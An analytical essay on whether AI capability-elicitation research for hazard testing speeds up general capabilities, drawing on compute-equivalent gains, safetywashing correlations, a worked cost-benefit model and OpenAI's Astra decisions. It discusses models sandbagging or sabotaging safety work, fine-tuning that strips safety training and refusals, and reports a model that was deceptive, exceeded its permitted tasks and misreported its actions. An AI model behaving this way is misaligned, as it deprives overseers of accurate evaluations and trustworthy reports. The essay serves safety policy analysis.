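To compare gains on different tests, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score. Then

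compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. By their estimate, training it took 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. On those tests, the gain was therefore more than

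(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7.

Toolformer's fine-tuning used only about a thousandth as much compute as its original training. But the model did not improve significantly at translation, even with a translation tool. A gain on some tests equivalent to 20 times more training compute therefore adds much less to general capabilities than actually using 20 times more, which would tend to improve a model across many tasks.

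Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in the individual figures, because they relied on results from other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their methods. Some comparisons involved different families of models, as with Toolformer and GPT-3, or large models that developers had not trained efficiently. For prompts that encourage a model to reason step by step, a second estimate based on newer models was much lower than the first.

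A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra compute does little for the task. If making a model ten times larger barely raises its score, even a modest improvement from a tool will count as a very large gain. For tasks that no model can do without a scaffold, the measure has no meaning. These problems make it hard to apply to recent results such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, where a different harness added 37 points. To convert those points into compute, someone would need to know how scores with the standard harness rise as training compute grows.

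Most of the surveyed techniques did not come from research on testing for hazards, so the survey shows how much such techniques can add, not how much elicitation studies have added. InstructGPT is closer to a case of spillover from safety research. OpenAI fine-tuned this 2022 model on human demonstrations, then used RL to make its answers match people's preferences. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gives this kind of preference training as an example of research that grew out of theories about AI alignment. Preference training later became standard practice for chatbots.

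Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain for following instructions was more than 3,900. They consider this figure too optimistic because human preferences were both the training goal and the measure of success. The gain was above 130 on three other language tests and zero on many others. Research that began with a safety purpose changed how developers train their products, though it left many of the model's measured abilities about the same.

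### How to measure spillover

Ren and colleagues developed a test for a related problem, which they call safetywashing: presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
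2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, and use it to give each model a single capabilities score. In their data, this one number accounts for about 71% of the variation in results.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on the safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree.

Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 40% as low. They found correlations of 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions that researchers use to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They conclude that many methods developed on such questions are general capability research labeled as something else.

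Their criticism also applies to many experiments on weak and partial supervision. One of ICM's tasks uses TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and a version of TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%. The twelve capability benchmarks include GSM8K, the source of ICM's school mathematics problems, and the two collections that supplied Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics problems and exam questions. A method that improves an ordinary model's results on these tasks could make the model more useful for many purposes.

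Ren and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which OpenAI later told Astra to underperform. They reversed the scores so that a higher number meant less hazardous knowledge. The reversed scores' correlations with general capabilities were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge. They conclude that nobody can easily pass off a capability gain as safety progress on this test, because the gain would lower the reversed score.

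An elicitation study, however, tries to raise the unreversed score, which goes up with general ability. The correlation can't show whether a particular method brought out one hazardous ability or improved the model at everything. Ren and colleagues' test compares benchmarks across many models, but researchers need to know what a method does to one model to measure spillover.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brier score, a measure of how accurate a model's stated probabilities are. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so a good Brier score may only mean that the model is capable. When researchers compare two ways of correcting one model's probabilities, the same measure can isolate the effect of the correction. Similarly, someone studying spillover could apply an elicitation method to one model and look for changes on a broad set of tests unrelated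 to the hazard. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular.

The comparison should also include training with plenty of correct labels, because that is what developers have for many ordinary tasks. PGR doesn't answer this question, since even a PGR of 0.97 means that a developer with correct labels would have done slightly better without the method. A more relevant measure is

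added value = score with ample labels and the method − score with ample labels alone.

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60, a model trained on its labels with a new method scores 75, and the same model trained on correct labels scores 80. The PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. If using the method with correct labels raises the score from 80 to 80.5, a developer who already has those labels gains only half a point from the method.

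ICM's labels beat 512 human labels but not 5,000, which suggests that its advantage shrinks as the number of human labels grows. This is not a full test of added value, because a mixture of the two kinds of label might have done better than either. A full test would also count reductions in human labeling and training time, which are useful to a developer even when the score stays the same.

Measurements on today's products could also miss spillover that appears later. Ren and colleagues discuss an argument that work on supervising superhuman systems is "late-stage capabilities" research, because developers will need such supervision once ordinary human labels are no longer good enough. They distrust such verbal arguments without measurements, but researchers could test this one by checking whether weak-supervision methods add more value as developers train models on tasks that people find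 harder to grade.

### Testers, developers and attackers

A tester needs to know the most that a model can do on one hazardous task, and often has only a few examples to train it on. A developer needs a model that is reliably better across the many things its customers do. The losses on ordinary benchmarks after weak fine-tuning would be a serious drawback for a product, but they would hardly matter in a hazard test, because the tester will discard the retrained model.

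Unreliable methods are also more useful to testers than to developers. If a method raises the score by 20 points in a quarter of training runs and lowers it by 5 in the rest, the average change is only 1.25 points. But a tester who runs it eight times has a 90% chance of at least one 20-point gain (1 − 0.75⁸) and can report the best score. A developer can also keep the best run, but only if the resulting model is good at everything the product has to do.

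Attackers' needs are much closer to a tester's. They may want a single harmful ability, and they can tolerate many failures. Red teams that estimate what an attacker could do deliberately imitate this situation, so their methods will tend to suit attackers too. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Some of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed need less than 0.01% of the original training compute for fine-tuning. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning a model of that size with these techniques would cost under $5,000.

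A published method may still give an attacker little that is new. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several papers from 2023 that had already shown how easily fine-tuning removes safety training. An attacker also needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, and correct demonstrations of the harmful task, which are scarce for attackers for the same reasons as for testers. The password-lock experiments used harmless tasks, so they do not supply such demonstrations. A paper that included worked solutions to a hazardous task would be far more useful to an attacker than one that only described how to train on them.

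The table compares what the main techniques offer to testers and to developers of general products.

| Technique | For a hazard test | For a general product |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, scaffolds and longer runs | Often raise scores on long tasks | Offer much the same benefit |
| RL with an automatic grader | Needs no demonstrations | Already common for mathematics and code |
| Labels from the model itself | Need no answer key | Save labelling, but can be worse than ample human labels |
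| Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations | Often removes sandbagging on the same task | Adds little where good examples are plentiful |
| Removing refusals | Shows what safety training conceals | Undoes a safeguard |
| Noise and grafting | Can reveal or undo some kinds of sandbagging | No clear use if the model already does its best |

Tools, scaffolds, longer runs and RL serve both groups best, but developers already had their own reasons to improve them. Noise and grafting are more distinctive of elicitation research, but they mostly undo a deliberate handicap. Elicitation research is most likely to give developers something they lack through self-labelling, especially for tasks such as judging a long report or a research plan, where good human labels are expensive and a program can't check the answer.

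## Whether the evaluation use justifies the spillover

A method such as self-labelling helps companies as well as testers. Whether it is worth developing depends on how often the better test prevents harm and on what the companies would have done without the research.

### Reasons to do the research

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, argues that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, because current methods of building general-purpose AI tend to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones. Some AI policy already assumes that developers can do this. If-then commitments, for example, are promises to take some precaution once a model passes a threshold of ability. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, points out that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations. People who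 disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such a promise, but it has no effect if the test puts a dangerous model below the threshold.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can do damage before anyone misuses it. Companies decide how heavily to guard a model's weights based on what they think a thief could do with them, and governments respond to what they believe models can do. Low estimates also let hidden abilities build up. If nobody has elicited an ability from models already in wide use, a prompt or scaffold published later may bring it out in all of them at once. Earlier research would have found the ability while the models were weaker and fewer people relied on them.

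On this view, some of the acceleration is also temporary. Suppose a method lets models reach some level of ability ten days sooner, but uses up an easy improvement that would have sped up a later, more dangerous stage by four days. The net acceleration is six days, and people get the other four back when they have more reason to use them well. But a published method can also inspire other methods, and a better product earns money for more research, so the ten days could just as well grow. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

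A published test score mostly informs officials and others who don't work with models every day, since engineers at AI companies already have a fair idea of what their models can do. Those engineers would find the training method behind it much more useful. The argument about surprise therefore supports publishing scores more strongly than it supports publishing methods.

Developers also have commercial reasons to elicit abilities, including some dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, introduced in November 2026, that the company trained to find exploitable security flaws. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the model is a variant of GPT-6 Astra and that it solved all 11 of one set of attack scenarios at least once, where Astra had solved 8. It scored 48.45% to Astra's 42.43% on another test, but on a third it solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra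 solved 96. OpenAI says the new model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Two months after releasing Astra, OpenAI had a version with more hacking skill, because security teams want that skill to find flaws in their own software. This commercial demand was enough without any request from safety researchers. The commercial motive is weaker for the most hazardous biology tasks, because few legitimate customers would pay for a model that can do them, and those tasks also have the fewest good labels.

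Elicitation may also help people get honest safety work out of models. Greenblatt and colleagues list several harms of failed elicitation besides mismeasuring risk. A misaligned model that understands its situation might do safety research or security work badly on purpose. If a developer uses one copy of a model to help supervise another, the supervising copy might systematically fail to point out problems. They add that making weaker models useful sooner might be safer, because a weaker model may be less likely to be catastrophically misaligned.

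Redwood Research's essay on capability elicitation is about risk assessment, but Redwood notes that its ideas also apply to getting safety work from powerful AI agents. In a later analysis, Redwood distinguishes between a model that hides an ability and a model that deliberately fails to learn one. A hazard tester cares mainly about hiding, because a model can't use an ability it doesn't have. A developer who wants safety research done has to prevent both, so methods that are good enough for a hazard test may not be good enough for this purpose. The developer also has to keep using the retrained model, which a tester discards after measuring it, and a model that does well on all the work people can grade might still sabotage the rest.

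This benefit comes with a lot of spillover. A method that gets a model to do its best at judging a safety research plan that no person can judge well would probably also work on a plan for building a more powerful model. Developers already want models that are good at research. As Redwood observes, every engineer working to improve a model would be working against any sandbagging on research in general. The case for separate safety funding is stronger when the sandbagging is confined to safety work, because ordinary product development might never address it.

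### Whether safety research should raise capabilities at all

Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), want researchers to judge safety work by how it changes the balance between safety and general capabilities. Suppose model A scores 50 on both safety and general ability. One improved version, B, scores 60 on safety and 50 on ability, and another, C, scores 60 on both. They consider B the clearer improvement and call C's extra ability a capabilities externality. The effect of that extra ability on safety is mixed, since a more intelligent model may avoid more failures but also do more harm.

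They therefore ask researchers to measure both quantities and to show that a method improves safety by more than general progress would. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs that a model wasn't prepared for. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a method improves safety beyond general progress only if it improves detection by more than its effect on accuracy would explain. More cautious researchers would aim for methods that hardly affect general ability.

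By this standard, a study that unlocks password-locked models looks like B, and a new way to train assistants without labels looks like C. The comparison is a little strained, because elicitation doesn't aim to make the tested model safer. Its benefit would be measured by the accuracy of the test, such as the share of a hidden ability that it finds. But such work fits within Hendrycks and Mazeika's framework. They describe monitoring research as identifying hazards, including a model's hidden functions, and warn that people may discover a latent ability only during deployment, when its effects may be irreversible. Their standard counts more against some methods of elicitation than against its purpose.

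They also ask which problems others are already working on. They say that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers could leave this work to others and apply the results. This is a problem for anyone who defends elicitation research by saying that developers would have found the same methods anyway. If a company will perfect self-labelling for its own products within a year, testers can adopt it then, and money meant for safety would do more good elsewhere. The defence therefore removes much of the credit for the better test along with much of the blame for acceleration.

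There are two replies. First, testers may need the method before a particular model is released, and waiting a year could be too long. Second, a company that develops a method for products has little commercial reason to test whether it works on a model that is hiding capabilities, or with only 16 examples of a hazardous task. Someone still has to run those tests, and a safety subsidy is probably most useful there.

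A method that catches few hidden abilities may also do harm by making people feel safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work creates a false perception of safety and leads companies to deploy models earlier. In 2022 they answered that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, though they wanted the field to be on guard later. By 2026 developers were publishing long test reports with their releases, so the objection has more force. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their own study might be too optimistic about elicitation. In the AI Security Institute's audit, training on the wrong tasks made the testers less suspicious of a model that was sandbagging.

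A developer could avoid most of this danger by adding safeguards when a weak method produces a high score, but never removing them because of a low one. The drawback is that the developer pays for a test that can't justify removing any safeguards, and keeps some that its users don't need.

### A worked comparison

Let H be the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if a model had some dangerous ability. The safety benefit of a new elicitation method is then

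benefit = m × c × d × H

where m is the chance that the model has the ability and the ordinary test misses it, c is the chance that the new method catches it, and d is the chance that the developer then adds the safeguards. With m = 0.10, c = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the benefit is 0.02H, or 2% of the harm. These values only illustrate the calculation, and nobody has good estimates of them.

If the new method misses the ability too, the developer may feel reassured and drop safeguards that it would otherwise have kept. Let r be the chance of this, and suppose that those safeguards would have prevented the same harm:

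cost of false reassurance = m × (1 − c) × r × H

With r = 0.1, this is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% of H.

Finally, let S be the harm from all the acceleration to which the method contributes, and k the share of that acceleration that would have happened anyway:

cost of acceleration = (1 − k) × S

If S is 5% of H and k is 0.9, this also comes to 0.5% of H. The net benefit is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1% of H. The table shows the results, as percentages of H, of changing one value at a time.

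| Change | Benefit | False reassurance | Acceleration | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Ordinary tests miss less (m = 0.02) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| The method catches less (c = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The developer acts less often (d = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Less would have happened anyway (k = 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| All of it would have happened anyway (k = 1) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

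For a commercially valuable method such as self-labelling, the share of acceleration that would have happened anyway can decide whether the research is justified. The net benefit in this example disappears once that share falls to 0.7. But the table is also based on the assumption that testers would not have had the method without the research. If there is a 90% chance that companies would have developed it in time and testers would have adopted it, the research is responsible for only a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the false reassurance. That leaves (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15% of H, which is less than the 0.5% harm from acceleration. The argument that the acceleration would have happened anyway therefore supports the research only if testers get something from it that product development would not have given them.

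Noise, grafting and the unlocking of model organisms have little commercial value, so S is close to zero. What remains is

net benefit = m × H × [c × d − (1 − c) × r]

This expression is positive, meaning the research helps, when d/r is greater than (1 − c)/c, regardless of how often ordinary tests miss an ability. With good demonstrations, c might be 0.9, so the developer would only have to be more than a ninth as likely to act on an alarming result as to relax after a reassuring one. With a weak teacher, c might be only 0.2, and the developer would have to be more than four times as likely to act as to relax. Under the rule that low scores never remove a safeguard, r is zero and the expression can't be negative.

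A method helps testers each time they use it on another model, but developers can reuse it too, so reuse alone doesn't show whether the evaluation use justifies the spillover.

### Whether test results change decisions

A capability test changed how OpenAI handled its Astra model in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning in all its uses as an agent, including training.

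By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers.

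Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's most capable broadly deployed model. The test results affected the timing of the release and who could use the riskiest abilities, but did not stop the release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and other safeguards covered some of the requests Astra did not refuse. Such restrictions prevent part of the harm. If they prevented half the harm assumed in the worked example, the net benefit would fall from 1% of the original H to 0.25%, because the loss from acceleration would stay the same.

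The restrictions also burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag ordinary activity as misuse, even in work unrelated to security. For customers who use the model through OpenAI's API, a flagged task stops.

It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's caution came from the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the early evidence about Astra, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI links its two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident. It kept certain larger training runs on hold for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. A company will probably take a bad test result more seriously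 if its agents have just attacked another firm.

None of the evidence that OpenAI cites for the Critical rating came from training Astra on weak or partial supervision. Ordinary benchmarks and experts were enough to support the rating, so weak-to-strong elicitation wasn't needed. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's further training raised several scores, but Atom Heart Magazine reports that the model has the same risk ratings as Astra. Better elicitation in September would probably have produced higher scores and the same classification. Elicitation can change a decision only when a model's measured score is below a threshold and its real ability is above it.

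A result of that kind would also be much easier to dispute than a working attack on a browser. If a model passes the threshold only after fine-tuning on 16 examples, a manager can object that the training taught it the skill. Weak-to-strong elicitation may therefore be less likely to change a decision than the Astra case suggests.

OpenAI's next decision was based on tests of a model's behavior, not its abilities. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped a release planned for October because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT, so test results can outweigh a commercial plan. But the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a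 hidden ability in a model that behaves well.

Anthropic moved in the other direction when it removed its earlier commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can still pause without having promised to, and OpenAI's decisions depended on its managers' judgement as well as its written framework. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise when a test result is inconvenient. Without one, an unwelcome result is probably less likely to change a decision.

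These cases make it implausible that d is zero, at least at OpenAI. They can't support 0.4 or any other particular figure, because companies are more likely to announce decisions they changed than results they set aside.

### Keeping the benefit and limiting the spillover

Researchers can develop a method on narrow data about the hazard and keep those data secret. A model fine-tuned on a few dangerous protocols is a poor general assistant, and the testers can delete it afterwards. Secrecy and deletion stop the data and the model from spreading, but a method for learning from 16 examples works on many subjects, so it spills over as soon as somebody publishes it.

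Secret data also make independent checking harder. Outsiders who can't see the demonstrations can't tell how much a low score after training means, or whether a high score came from test questions that closely resembled the training examples. OpenAI's internal test of 20 browser flaws has this drawback, although the software's maintainers can at least confirm the two new flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to them. Biology often has no such third party. Testers can publish the same procedure on a harmless task, as the password-lock studies did, but readers must then trust that the hazardous task works the same way.

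Testers could also restrict publication of the method by releasing only the score, sharing the method only with other testers, or waiting to publish. Waiting helps only until someone else finds the method, so it helps more when nobody else is close to the idea. If companies would discover it within three months, withholding it for a year prevents at most three months of acceleration, and testers who don't have it may miss a dangerous capability in the meantime. Restricting the method also keeps it from outsiders, who have the least experience with such methods and most need to examine them.

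Restricted publication would make it harder for readers to notice disagreements like the one between Anthropic's two accounts of its Claude Sonnet 4 trial. They could notice this one only because both accounts gave details instead of just stating the result.

Secure access lets outsiders test a model without taking its weights. They could fine-tune and measure it on the developer's computers, then delete the result. OpenAI planned to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on Astra, and to recommend security controls to outside partners for riskier evaluations. Secure access protects the model and lets outsiders check the developer's claims directly, but the developer decides who gets access, for how long, and whether they may train the model.

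The conditions for access can be demanding, as they are in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving security professionals access to its cyber models. According to Atom Heart Magazine, organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber must prove their identity, accept limits on what they do, and pass a review of their plans and security. Individual researchers need an invitation, a legal declaration and a physical security key. The Vanguard USA repeats a complaint, first reported by TechCrunch, that limits on one tier of the programme leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Daybreak is mainly for defensive work and authorised attacks, but the same conditions would shut out many small research groups that might want to check a hazard test.

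Public bodies can get through such a process more easily. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. It also describes a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers, who worked for neither the AI developer nor the agency, could check the findings, and they confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. A government tester could arrange a similar outside check for a hazard test by having a second institution repeat the training on the same secure system.

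Testers also have secrets to protect, because a developer that can read their demonstrations could train later models on them. The Vanguard USA reports that Daybreak customers can keep their usage out of OpenAI's training data, and outside testers would need at least the same protection. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, since otherwise the public would still see only the results the developer liked.

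The best publication policy depends on the method. Noise, grafting and experiments on password-locked models have so little commercial use that secrecy would prevent almost no spillover, and open publication lets other groups find the methods' faults. A delay makes more sense for a new way of training without labels, with other testers getting the details first. For the hazardous demonstrations, giving outsiders secure access allows more independent checking than secrecy does, as long as they may run the training themselves.
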